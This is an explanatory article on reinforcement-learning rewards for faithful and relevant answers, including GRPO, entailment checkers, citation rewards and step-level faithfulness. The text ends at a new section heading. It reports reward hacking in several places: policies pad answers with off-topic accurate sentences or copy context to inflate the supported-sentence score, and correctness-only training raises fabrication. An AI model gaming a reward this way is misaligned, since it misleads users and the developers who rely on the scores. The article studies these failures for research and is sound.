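# Rewarding faithful and relevant answers in reinforcement learning for instruction following

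## The training setup and what the two rewards are meant to measure

A language model follows instructions when it does what a written request asks, within any limits the request sets on form or content. Many requests come with a text. For example, a lawyer might paste in a contract and ask when it expires, or a search engine might fetch five web pages and have a model write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The answer can state things the text doesn't support, or it can leave the question unanswered. Reinforcement learning can be used to train against both failures. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. This requires a faithfulness reward, which measures whether the text supports the answer, and a separate relevance reward, which measures whether the answer addresses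 the question.

### The task and one training step

The input has three parts. The instruction sets the task and its limits ("answer in one paragraph, from the report only"), the question is what the user wants to know, and the context is the text the answer must be based on. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, and a grader gives it a numerical score. A grader is any program or model that scores answers during training. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) use a checker as the grader, which is a model that estimates the probability that the context supports each sentence of the answer.

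The reward is usually a single number for the whole answer, given after the last word. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call this an outcome-level reward and describe rewards in general as proxies for the ground truth. A policy can increase its reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking or gaming.

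The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. One step starts with a single prompt, for which the current policy samples a group of G answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 and Pham and colleagues use 8. The grader gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

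The advantage is the signed weight of the update. Every token (word or word fragment) of answer i receives the same Aᵢ; a positive value makes those tokens more probable and a negative value makes them less so. For each token the algorithm maximizes

min(ρ · Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The clipping removes any gain from pushing that ratio far from 1 in one step. The last term is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually the one from which training began.

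Four answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of about 0.35, and advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 produce the same advantages, so a difference that may be only grader noise can change the policy as much as a real one. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces a bias to dividing by the standard deviation. On very easy or very hard prompts the rewards barely differ, so the divisor shrinks and the updates can become unstable. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes this divisor and also stops dividing by the answer's length, which had biased training toward long responses. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Another variant, DAPO, leaves such groups out, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and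 DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains.

The advantage applies to the answer as a whole, which matters for long answers because training reinforces a fabricated sentence in a high-scoring answer as much as the sound sentences around it.

### Faithfulness, relevance and four answers

Faithfulness is how well the context supports what the answer states, and relevance is how well the answer addresses the question. A faithfulness grader needs to compare the answer only with the context, and a relevance grader only with the question, so an answer can score high on one and low on the other.

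Suppose the question is why a company's revenue fell last year. The context is the company's annual report, which attributes the fall to the loss of a large customer and a strike at one plant. The policy samples four answers.

| Answer | Content | Sentences the report supports | Addresses the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The customer and the strike in detail, with one sales figure that is not in the report | 9 of 10 | Yes |
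| B | An accurate summary of the report's chapter on the pension fund | All | No |
| C | The customer, the strike, and price cuts by a competitor that appears nowhere in the report | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| D | "The company faced challenges last year." | All | In name only |

B is fully faithful to the report but useless to the person who asked, and a checker given only the report and the answer will find no fault in it. C answers the question directly but adds a competitor that isn't in the report, which a judge (a language model with a grading prompt) cannot detect without the report. A and C each contain one unsupported sentence, so whether A counts as the better answer depends on whether the grader uses the number of errors or their share of the answer.

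D is harder to classify. It is true, the report supports it, and it is about the right company and year, but it doesn't explain why revenue fell. The question already implies that the company had difficulties, so the sentence could almost be written without the report. Pham and colleagues call a sentence vacuous if the checker accepts it when given only the question instead of the passages.

### Qualities that are easy to confuse with these two

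An answer is factual if it is true of the world, whatever the context contains. The literature on hallucination makes the same distinction between intrinsic errors, which depart from a supplied source, and extrinsic errors, which get the facts wrong. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarizes this usage. The sentence about the competitor in answer C would be factual but still unfaithful if the competitor really did cut its prices. If the annual report misstates the length of the strike, an answer that repeats the mistake is faithful but false. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that a program that extracts clinical notes should stay faithful to its source in this way, keeping the symptoms a patient described even where they conflict with medical knowledge.

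Researchers separate the two qualities by editing the context. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, wrote passages in which the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić, then asked for the head of state of Moore's country of citizenship. They count "Željko Komšić" as the faithful answer and call "Charles III", which comes from the model's memory, a stubborn one. On their simplest questions, with a single altered fact, GPT-4o gave the answer in the passage 12.1% of the time and the real-world answer 56.7% of the time, while the older and much smaller Llama-2-7B followed the passage 61.5% of the time. Many users would prefer GPT-4o's behavior here, so developers have a reason to decide before training whether a product should report its sources or correct them.

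Correctness means agreement with a reference answer, and it can fall while faithfulness rises. When Pham and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with the share of supported sentences as the only reward, that share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the rate at which answers contained the expected facts fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

Completeness is how much of the necessary content an answer includes. An answer that names the strike but omits the lost customer is faithful and relevant but incomplete. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) score faithfulness and completeness separately for medical answers. They measure faithfulness by the fabrication rate, which is the share of claims that lack a citation or that the cited evidence does not support, and completeness by overlap with the claims physicians thought an answer should contain. Two of the systems they compared had nearly equal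 completeness scores, 62.4 and 62.5, but one fabricated 25.2% of its claims and the other 17.7%.

"Faithfulness" can also mean that a model's stated reasoning is what actually produced its answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests this by altering an intermediate step and checking whether the final answer changes to match. A policy could recall the strike from its training data without using the annual report, and its answer would still be faithful in this topic's sense if the report supported it. Chen and colleagues state that their reward can enforce only that the evidence supports the answer, not that it causally influences the answer. They did test for influence by replacing the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text, which lowered accuracy by 17 points in the model they had trained for faithfulness and by 5 points in the one they had trained only for correct answers.

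Faithfulness in the two senses can change in opposite directions within one model family. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that the self-explanations of OLMo 3 models became more informative about the models' behavior over the later stages of training. Zahraei and colleagues found that an OLMo 3 model became worse at reporting on sources it disagreed with over some of the same stages. Readers should also check definitions before comparing numbers, because some authors use the word in yet another sense. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), "faithfulness" means following instructions.

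### Why instruction-following training needs a faithfulness term

In an early test, training a model to follow instructions made it less faithful, even when the instruction asked for faithfulness. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on tasks that depend on a context: question answering over passages and news summarization. They then tuned it on about 257,000 instruction-and-response pairs from public collections, after removing examples that came with a context. This was supervised tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, not reinforcement learning.

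GPT-4's rating of the model's instruction following rose from 0.30 to 0.74. On abstractive tasks, where the model must phrase the answer itself, faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The conventional score for task quality hardly moved (0.34 to 0.32), so that score alone would not have revealed the drop. On extractive tasks, where the answer is a span of the passage, faithfulness fell relatively little. These declines occurred even though the test prompts included an instruction not to add information beyond the passages.

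Length could explain the drop in faithfulness, because the instruction data contained long responses and a longer answer has more room for unsupported statements. Wu and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers no longer than the reference and at answers more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, and fell further in the group with longer answers.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with Vicuna-7B, a LLaMA-7B that its makers had already tuned on chat conversations. Further tuning on context-bound tasks made it more faithful but cut its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Here, changes in answer length explain a good part of the loss. In a separate comparison, the score fell by 36.8% overall but by 22.0% among answers whose length had barely changed.

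Training on a mixture of the two kinds of data recovered most of the lost performance. The mixed model scored 0.80 for faithfulness on abstractive tasks and 0.75 for instruction following, compared with 0.43 and 0.79 for the original Vicuna. Wu and colleagues then propose RESET, which adds rejection sampling. The mixed model writes several answers to each prompt under different sampling settings, external graders score them for task quality and for faithfulness or instruction following, and the model trains for one more pass on the best answer to each prompt. With 8,000 such examples, the two scores rose to 0.85 and 0.76. A version with only 2,000 examples, selected more carefully, reached 0.92 and 0.77. RESET resembles GRPO, except that the model learns only from the best answer in each group. The faithfulness gains deserve some caution because the same kind of grader selected the training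 answers and scored the final evaluation, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting to it. They also tested only 7-billion-parameter models from 2023.

The training data is a plausible cause. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) attributes the effect to training examples that a model can answer without looking at the context. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) supports this explanation, finding that tuning on instructions that require strict adherence to a given set of claims kept the model well grounded.

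On newer models, the loss of faithfulness to the context looks narrower. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. When the prompt stated a false fact in one bare sentence, the Llama base model went along with it 67.5% of the time and the tuned version 26.3%, with similar drops in the other two families. When a coherent passage contained the same false fact, the Llama base model went along with it 98.3% of the time and the tuned version 95.4%, and the largest drop in any family was 12 percentage points. Retrieved documents are much more like the passage than the bare sentence. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) also found, across 18 models, that tuned versions tend to follow the context less than base versions. However,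 its contexts are also short false assertions, which are often sensible to resist.

The loss is easiest to see when a source contradicts what the model has learned. Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in whether the central claim agrees with the model's beliefs or contradicts them, and measured how much less often a model summarized the contradicting version faithfully. All 22 checkpoints were close to perfect on the agreeing version. For Tulu 3 70B, an open model with published intermediate stages, the gap was 4.2 percentage points after supervised tuning and 31.2 after preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It was 31.4 after a final stage of reinforcement learning on automatically verifiable tasks. In a separate run, rebuilding the preference pairs so that faithful summaries of contradicting sources counted as the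 better answers cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. These experiments don't repeat the two-stage design of Wu and colleagues, but they suggest that a current model can pass an ordinary faithfulness test and still misreport sources that contradict what it has learned.

In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), Qwen3 models tuned with more context became more accurate when the context supported the right answer, but generally less robust when it was missing or wrong. Some developers handle the competing aims of following instructions and using evidence in separate stages. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning on instructions first, then adds a stage for using evidence in long contexts.

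Reinforcement learning does not make a model faithful unless the reward measures faithfulness. With GRPO and a reward for correct final answers only, the medical model of Chen and colleagues gained about 5 points of accuracy over its supervised starting point, but its fabrication rate rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. A judge's rating of relevance rose from 3.55 to 3.85 out of 5, while its rating of factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82. That model chose its own searches, which gave it more freedom to ignore evidence than a policy with a fixed context has. But *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a context, reports a similar, milder effect. Rewarding task performance alone raised the task score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a faithfulness reward reversed the decline in both experiments. In the medical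 one, fabrication dropped to 4.7% and accuracy stayed at 75%.

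## How a faithfulness reward is computed

The standard faithfulness reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the context supports. A program splits the answer into sentences, and a checker estimates the probability that the context supports each one. A sentence counts as supported if its probability passes a threshold. Other rewards infer support indirectly, for example from how much a document raises the probability of the answer. Some also apply to the model's reasoning, not just its final answer.

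### The share of supported sentences

For an answer y with n sentences y₁, …, yₙ and a context P, Pham and colleagues write the reward as

R(y) = (1/n) · Σₛ 1[g(yₛ, P) ≥ κ]

Here g(yₛ, P) is the checker's probability, between 0 and 1, that the context supports sentence s. The threshold κ is 0.5, and 1[…] equals 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the policy writes four sentences to answer the earlier question of why a company's revenue fell, and a checker compares them with the annual report. The probabilities in the table are made up.

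| Sentence | Checker's probability | Supported at 0.5 | Graded credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue fell because the company lost a large customer. | 0.97 | Yes | 0.96 |
| A strike at one plant also cut production. | 0.93 | Yes | 0.90 |
| The strike lasted about six weeks. | 0.56 | Yes | 0.16 |
| A competitor's price cuts took away further sales. | 0.04 | No | 0 |

Three of the four sentences pass, so the reward is 0.75. The third barely passes, perhaps because the report gives the strike's first and last days and the checker has to infer the duration. With a threshold of 0.6, the reward would be 0.5.

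If the policy learns to leave out the competitor, the reward rises to 1, as intended. But it also rises to 0.9 if the policy keeps the competitor and adds six accurate sentences about the pension fund, because the formula does not include the question. Sentences copied from the report also receive full reward, and trained policies exploit this weakness.

The last column of the table shows an alternative to the yes-or-no test. In their own method, Pham and colleagues give a sentence with probability p the credit

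φ(p) = max(0, 1 − ln p / ln κ)

which is 0 at the threshold and 1 at certainty. When they put the yes-or-no test back, a 9-billion-parameter model made more unsupported statements in the sentences it had written itself, on all five test collections. On questions from experts, for example, the share rose from 3.7% to 4.4%. The differences are small but consistent. Their explanation is that graded credit pulls the policy toward sentences the checker is sure of. It also leaves the policy something to learn from when every sentence passes, since yes-or-no credits would then all be equal.

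### Entailment checkers

The checker is usually an entailment model, a classifier that takes a source text and a statement and estimates the probability that the statement follows from the source. Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model* (HHEM) is an open example. When the source is "A man walks into a bar and buys a drink", an early version gives 0.61 to "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub". This statement would pass a threshold of 0.5, although the man in the source only buys the drink. When the source is "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny", the model gives 0.003 to "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg".

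This early version could read only 512 tokens, counting source and statement together. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, which announces a later version, reports that the open model can process a combined 2k tokens in under 1.5 seconds on a desktop processor.

A sentence is harder to check when it contains several facts or when its support is spread across the source. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes how to generate training examples of this kind. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into separate facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all these sentences. Leaving one sentence out produces a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. A checker trained on such pairs has to verify every fact and combine information across sentences.

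The resulting model has 770 million parameters. On ten collections of human-labeled claims, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

Small checkers suit reinforcement learning because training requires many checks. Scoring a group of eight four-sentence answers takes 32 checks per prompt. At those 2024 prices, a run over 10,000 prompts would cost about $6 with the small model and $2,600 with GPT-4. Pham and colleagues use a later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters, which is larger but still runs on a developer's own hardware.

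MiniCheck evaluates each sentence on its own, so it might be given "It lasted six weeks" without the earlier sentence showing that "it" means a strike. When GPT-4 first rewrote the sentences to make sense on their own, between 11% and 57% of the claims changed in seven of the collections, but accuracy did not improve. This may be because the source document usually makes the missing subject easy to guess.

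MiniCheck also scores a sentence against each document separately and keeps the highest score, so a sentence that correctly combines information from two documents can fail unless the developer joins the documents into one input.

Checkers also make mistakes unrelated to these assumptions. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that, because existing detectors have limitations, Vectara has since built a prompted judge that uses human-labeled examples.

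### Sentences or claims

An answer can also be split into claims, each stating a single fact. *RAG-Zeval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness as the fraction of these claims that the passages support. The choice of unit can change the reward considerably.

In an example from *MiniCheck*, a model summarizes a radio interview about flight delays by writing that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview disagreed only about labor, so one of the sentence's four facts is wrong. The sentence scores 0 when graded as a whole, because it passes only if all its facts do, but 3 out of 4 when each fact is graded separately.

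Claim-level scoring gives partial credit and shows where the error is, but it takes more computation. Sentences in *MiniCheck*'s collections typically contain two to four facts, so checking each fact separately takes two to four times as many checks as checking whole sentences. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 facts, so checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls.

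The extra work of splitting sentences into facts did not improve the verdicts. It changed GPT-4's balanced accuracy by +0.3 points and the 770-million-parameter checker's by −1.4. However, the experiment recombined the facts into one verdict per sentence, failing the sentence if any fact failed, so it does not test whether partial credit makes a better training signal.

Li and colleagues reduce the computation needed by training a single 7-billion-parameter evaluator to split an answer into claims, quote the evidence for each claim and judge it in one pass. To train it without human-labeled claims, they generate answers that rely on the passage to different degrees, by adjusting how strongly the passage influences each word, and reward the evaluator for ranking the answers in the right order.

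Its preferences matched those of human annotators in 99.2% of cases, compared with 93.0% for the same model before training. But the test was fairly easy. One answer in each pair came from a model that was not given the source, and a simple measure of word overlap matched the annotators 90% of the time. Li and colleagues built the model for evaluation and did not use it to reward a policy in their experiments.

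### The all-or-nothing version

A stricter reward gives 1 only if every sentence passes and 0 otherwise. The four-sentence answer above then scores 0, as do answers A and C from the earlier table. Padding the four-sentence answer with accurate sentences about the pension fund no longer raises its score, because the sentence about the invented competitor still fails.

The strict reward gives the policy no credit for partial improvement. If every answer in a group contains at least one error, all the rewards are 0 and GRPO learns nothing from the prompt. The strict reward also favors short answers. If each sentence has an independent 95% chance of passing, a five-sentence answer earns the reward 77% of the time and a twenty-sentence answer 36% of the time, even though the expected share of supported sentences is 95% for both.

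Requiring every sentence to be faithful is a much stricter test for long texts. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on questions about news articles. A judge found 67.4% of its final answers faithful to the article, but only 6% of its reasoning traces were free of unfaithful sentences. Some of those sentences had little bearing on the answer, and counting only the steps most relevant to it raised the 6% to 39.1%.

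### Origins in summarization

Entailment rewards come from research on summarization, where a summary should contain only what the article supports. Earlier reinforcement learning for summarization used rewards based on human preferences or reference summaries, which people had to collect. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used a reward that needs only the article and the generated summary.

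An 11-billion-parameter classifier estimates the probability that the article entails the whole summary, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6, so summaries with a probability near zero receive a much lower reward than those with a middling one. A second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the original summarization model, with a weight of 0.1 in the main version.

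They trained on XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. According to an earlier analysis, the articles entail only about 20% of these summaries, so a model trained to imitate them also learns to fabricate.

After training, the share of summaries that the classifier accepted rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. Human raters, who had to reject a summary for even a slight deviation, judged 56.6% of a sample fully attributable to the article, up from 27.3%. Their judgments confirm the improvement, but the classifier accepted a much larger share of summaries than they did, both before and after training. The summaries also became shorter, from 21.7 words to 17.7 on average, and took more of their words from the article, but raters found that they captured the important information better.

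Filtering the training data with the same classifier and then training by imitation helped much less, and the raters accepted 31.3% of those summaries. With a stronger penalty for drift and less random sampling, reinforcement learning gave a smaller improvement, to 39.0%, and changed the summaries less in other respects.

Checking the whole text at once works for a one-sentence summary, but for a long answer it would give a single verdict without showing which sentence caused it. Splitting the answer into sentences and checking each one solves this problem.

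### Rewarding answers that lead to the right short answer

Some rewards don't use a checker to judge whether the context supports the answer. CANOE, the method in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), instead tests whether a long answer contains enough of the right information to replace the context.

The training questions come from a database of facts, each consisting of two entities and a relation between them. GPT-4o writes a question and a passage from each fact, with one of the entities as the correct answer. Some questions require the model to connect up to four facts. Some passages contain irrelevant material, and others replace the true fact with a false one, so a model that answers from memory gets the question wrong. This process produced 10,000 training examples without human labeling.

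For each question, the policy writes its reasoning, a long answer in full sentences, and a short answer of a few words. The reward is the sum of three scores, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the short answer exactly matches the correct one, and the second is 1 if the format is correct. For the third, the program replaces the original passage with the long answer and asks the model the question again. This score is 1 if the model then produces the correct short answer.

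The third score exists because exact matching alone did not work. In early experiments, policies trained only on short answers began to copy spans of the passage and lost the ability to write long answers.

Training with CANOE raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over 11 tasks by 22.6%, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way outscored GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. This comparison calls for caution because several of the tests contain deliberately false passages like those in the training data. On one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer exactly matched the passage's only 26% of the time. A low score on that test partly reflects a preference for true answers, as with the Bobby Moore passages.

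The substitution test cannot detect errors that leave the short answer intact. If the question is where Super Mario comes from, a long answer that correctly says Japan but includes a made-up date and designer still leads the model to answer "Japan". The test partly measures relevance, since a long answer that doesn't address the question won't lead the model to the right short answer unless the model already knows it.

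### Rewarding answers that depend on the documents

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, measure how much the answer depends on the evidence. Their reward uses the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes an answer with all the retrieved documents in view, and the program adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. It then removes one supporting document at a time and recomputes the sum. The reward uses the document whose removal lowers the sum the most:

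E(y) = log P(y | all documents) − log P(y | all documents except the most important one)

Suppose a 16-token answer has a log-probability of −12 with all the documents, −20 without the page on the lost customer and −15 without the page on the strike. E is then 8, so the answer is almost 3,000 times as probable with the customer page as without it.

Using E directly as the reward would favor long answers, because every additional token can add to E. Tan and colleagues divide E by the square root of the number of tokens, so the example earns 8 / 4 = 2. An answer four times as long needs an E twice as large to earn the same reward. They also set the reward to 0 when E is below a threshold, since small differences may be noise.

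On a benchmark that uses placeholders to keep models from relying on memory, models trained with this reward scored more than 3 points higher than their counterparts in every comparison. This reward also outperformed a reward for correct answers on questions that require combining several documents.

The reward measures how much the document influences the answer, which is close to the causal sense of faithfulness that the reward of Chen and colleagues could not enforce. But a document can influence an answer without supporting it. If a policy reads the strike page and misstates which plant was affected, its wording may still come from that page. An accurate statement earns little reward if the policy had already learned the fact, because removing the document hardly changes the statement's probability. Tan and colleagues also point out that an answer can be "faithfully wrong" if the document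 is mistaken, so they combine the reward with one for correctness.

A simpler approach is to count shared words. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) adds a bonus for overlap between the model's reasoning and the passages known to contain the evidence, and subtracts a penalty for overlap with distracting passages. The paper includes the penalty because the bonus alone would also reward copying the entire context. This method needs no checker, but it can miss errors, since adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while barely changing the overlap.

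### Rewarding citations

A citation reward makes the answer name its sources. In the basic version, which Tan and colleagues use as a baseline, annotators have marked the documents needed to answer each question. The reward is the share of those documents whose citation marker appears in the answer:

R_cite = (number of required documents cited) / (number of required documents)

An answer that cites one of two required documents scores 0.5. Computing the score takes only a text search for citation markers, but it ignores what the cited sentences say and where the markers appear. An answer that cites every retrieved document scores 1, because the formula does not penalize unnecessary citations. A good answer with a misspelled marker loses credit, and Tan and colleagues consider such formatting errors a major source of noise.

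A stricter version rewards a statement only if the sources it cites are sufficient to support it. The supported-share formula can do this if the checker receives only the passages cited for each sentence instead of the whole context. For example, a sentence about the strike that cites the page on the pension fund fails, even though another page supports it. Chen and colleagues apply the same principle in the fabrication rate they use for medical answers.

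The stricter reward requires about as many checks as the ordinary supported share, and each check covers less text. It also makes an answer easier for a reader to verify. However, the checker's errors still affect the reward, and it still does not test whether the statement answers the question.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can be unfaithful to the context even when the answer is correct. In the human-labeled test set of *GRACE*, 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. A reward for correct answers also reinforces the unfaithful steps in those traces.

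The simplest remedy is to apply the supported share to reasoning steps. *GRACE* counts a step as faithful if the context supports its claims or if they follow logically from the context. This definition is broader than direct support, because a reasoning step often combines facts that the context states separately. A 4-billion-parameter model, tuned on traces that several judges had labeled, decides whether each step is faithful. The reward for a trace is

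R = format penalty + answer score + share of faithful steps

The format penalty is −1 if the trace lacks numbered steps or a final answer, and 0 otherwise. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6 on step faithfulness when trained with the step reward, compared with 63.6 when trained on task score alone. Scores from a second judge, from a different model family, showed almost the same pattern. The task scores also improved.

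The effect was smaller in larger models. Training on task score alone left the 4-billion-parameter model's faithfulness almost unchanged (77.3 to 77.7) and lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's from 78.3 to 76.1. The step reward raised these scores to 78.7 and 79.1. Because the reward is a share, a policy could in principle also raise it by adding steps that restate the context.

Nie and colleagues use the step scores more selectively in FaithRL, a name that another paper also uses. HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence of the reasoning with the context and scores the sentence +1 if it is faithful and −1 if it is not. These scores apply only when the final answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, every token receives the wrong-answer reward, so faithful reasoning cannot offset a wrong answer.

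FaithRL also cuts the reasoning off at an unfaithful sentence and has the policy write a new continuation from the faithful part. This gives two traces with the same beginning and different endings. If the original earns 0 and the new version earns 1, the shared beginning receives the average, 0.5. The unfaithful ending is 0.5 below that average and the new one is 0.5 above it, so the policy can learn which part of the trace went wrong. To keep the number of traces the same as in ordinary GRPO, FaithRL starts with half as many and adds one continuation or fresh sample for each.

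In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, FaithRL raised answer faithfulness from 66.2% to 79.8% and answer accuracy from 44.9 to 62.3. Ordinary GRPO reached 77.3% faithfulness, but its accuracy fell to 38.7. Averaged over the models tested, FaithRL beat the best alternative by 7.3 points on accuracy but only 1.7 on faithfulness. By these measures, its main benefit was therefore more accurate answers. A prompted judge measured the faithfulness of the answers instead of HHEM, the grader used in training, so the result does not depend on that grader.

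Nie and colleagues also tested whether unfaithful reasoning matters when the answer is right. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unfaithful sentences, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 59.5% of these questions unfaithfully. This figure probably overstates the typical risk, because for each case they kept only the question, out of five, that caused the most errors.

Scoring every sentence has a weakness, because reasoning contains remarks such as "Let me check the next paragraph", which the context neither supports nor contradicts. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sentences they detected as unfaithful may be such remarks.

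Models that run their own searches need additional checks because the context changes as they work. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) divides the model's work into reasoning, search queries, retrieved information and a final answer. Its method, VERITAS, checks whether each query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search uses the retrieved information, and whether the last piece of reasoning supports the answer.

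The largest problem appeared in the middle check. In Search-R1, a search model trained only for correct answers, the reasoning made proper use of the retrieved information 56.4% of the time on questions that require several documents, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Calling such a large judge at every turn of training would be expensive, so VERITAS uses a distilled reward model trained to reproduce the judge's verdicts.

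The reward model and the judge agreed on 84.7% of the cases from Search-R1 on those questions, but the rate varied with the model being evaluated. On a set of simpler questions, agreement ranged from 73.2% to 96.2% across six models, and the reward model was more lenient than the judge for five of them. A reward model that works well on one policy's reasoning may be less accurate on another's, which matters because the policy keeps changing during training.

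These rewards improved the model's use of retrieved information by about 14% over Search-R1 and the support for its final answers by about 7.7%. Task accuracy also rose. The size of such gains depends on the measure. For the same Search-R1 answers, a text search found the answer in the preceding reasoning 77.4% of the time, while an entailment model classified the answer as supported only 46.1% of the time.

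The check on the final answer compares it only with the last piece of reasoning, not with the documents. If the model misread a document earlier, the answer can still agree with the mistaken reasoning, so VERITAS depends on the middle check to catch that error.

### Labels and computation

Rewards that compare an answer directly with its context need no labels, so they work with any prompt that includes a text. Other rewards need a known answer or a list of the supporting documents, which favors short factual questions. CTRL-RAG, for example, trains on two public collections of questions that require several documents. CANOE avoids the shortage of labeled questions by generating its own, but training on them helps with real documents only to the extent that the skill transfers.

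| Reward | Labels needed | Extra computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported share of sentences (Pham and colleagues) | None | One checker call per sentence |
| Supported share of claims (Li and colleagues) | None | One pass of a 7-billion-parameter evaluator |
| Entailment of the whole text (Roit and colleagues) | None | One call to an 11-billion-parameter classifier |
| CANOE (Si and colleagues) | Correct short answer | One more short answer from the model |
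| CTRL-RAG (Tan and colleagues) | Supporting documents | Recomputing the answer's probability once for each supporting document removed |
| Basic citation reward | Supporting documents | A text search |
| Step share (*GRACE*) | Correct answer | A verdict on every step from a 4-billion-parameter model |
| FaithRL (Nie and colleagues) | Correct answer | One HHEM call per sentence of reasoning |
| VERITAS (Zhou and colleagues) | Correct answer | Checks at every search turn and on the final answer |

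## How a relevance reward is computed

A relevance reward scores how well the answer addresses the question, which the supported share doesn't measure. A relevance grader can label the whole answer or each claim, compare the answer with another one, or infer which question it would fit. Most of these graders take only the question and the answer as input. This uses little compute, but they can't check whether the context supports the answer.

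### A yes-or-no judge

The simplest relevance grader is a judge that reads the question, the answer and a criterion such as "the answer addresses the question", and returns True or False. *Grad2Reward* (2026) writes the general form of such a reward as

r = w · 1[the judge returns True]

where w is the credit for meeting the criterion. This takes one call per answer, but a single label cannot express degrees. Answer D from the earlier table ("The company faced challenges last year") is about the right company and year but explains nothing. The judge has to give it the same label as either the full explanation or the pension summary.

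The label is also useless when every answer in a group gets the same one. If a judge accepts all eight answers, the group's mean rises by as much as each answer's reward, so the advantages are the same as without the judge. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a constant judge score adds nothing to the ranking within a GRPO group, and a nearly constant score adds almost nothing. Relevance labels are prone to this problem because most answers from a capable model are at least on topic.

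*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a binary relevance label to train a model that answers factual questions from memory. The model writes its reasoning and then a list of claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A filter keeps only the claims whose confidence is above a threshold, and a prompted model turns them into a fluent answer. A judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, reads the question and this answer and returns the label. Liu and Wang include the label because the trained model could otherwise earn reward with correct statements that don't address the question.

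Judging the filtered answer makes sense because the filter may remove the one claim that answers the question. However, the filter's confidence threshold is 0 when the relevance reward is computed and 0.8 when the finished model is tested. If the policy gives that claim a confidence of 0.4, the judge sees it during training, but the filter removes it from the answer the user sees.

This stage of training also rewards the policy for claims that can be verified and claims that match its own reasoning. Relevance improved more than either of these, although the same Llama model was the judge in both training and evaluation. In a later stage, only relevant answers can receive a positive reward.

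The prompt instructs the judge to write its own answer to the question and then decide whether that answer or the policy's is better. A "yes" label therefore means that the judge rated the policy's answer as better than its own.

### Comparison with a reference answer

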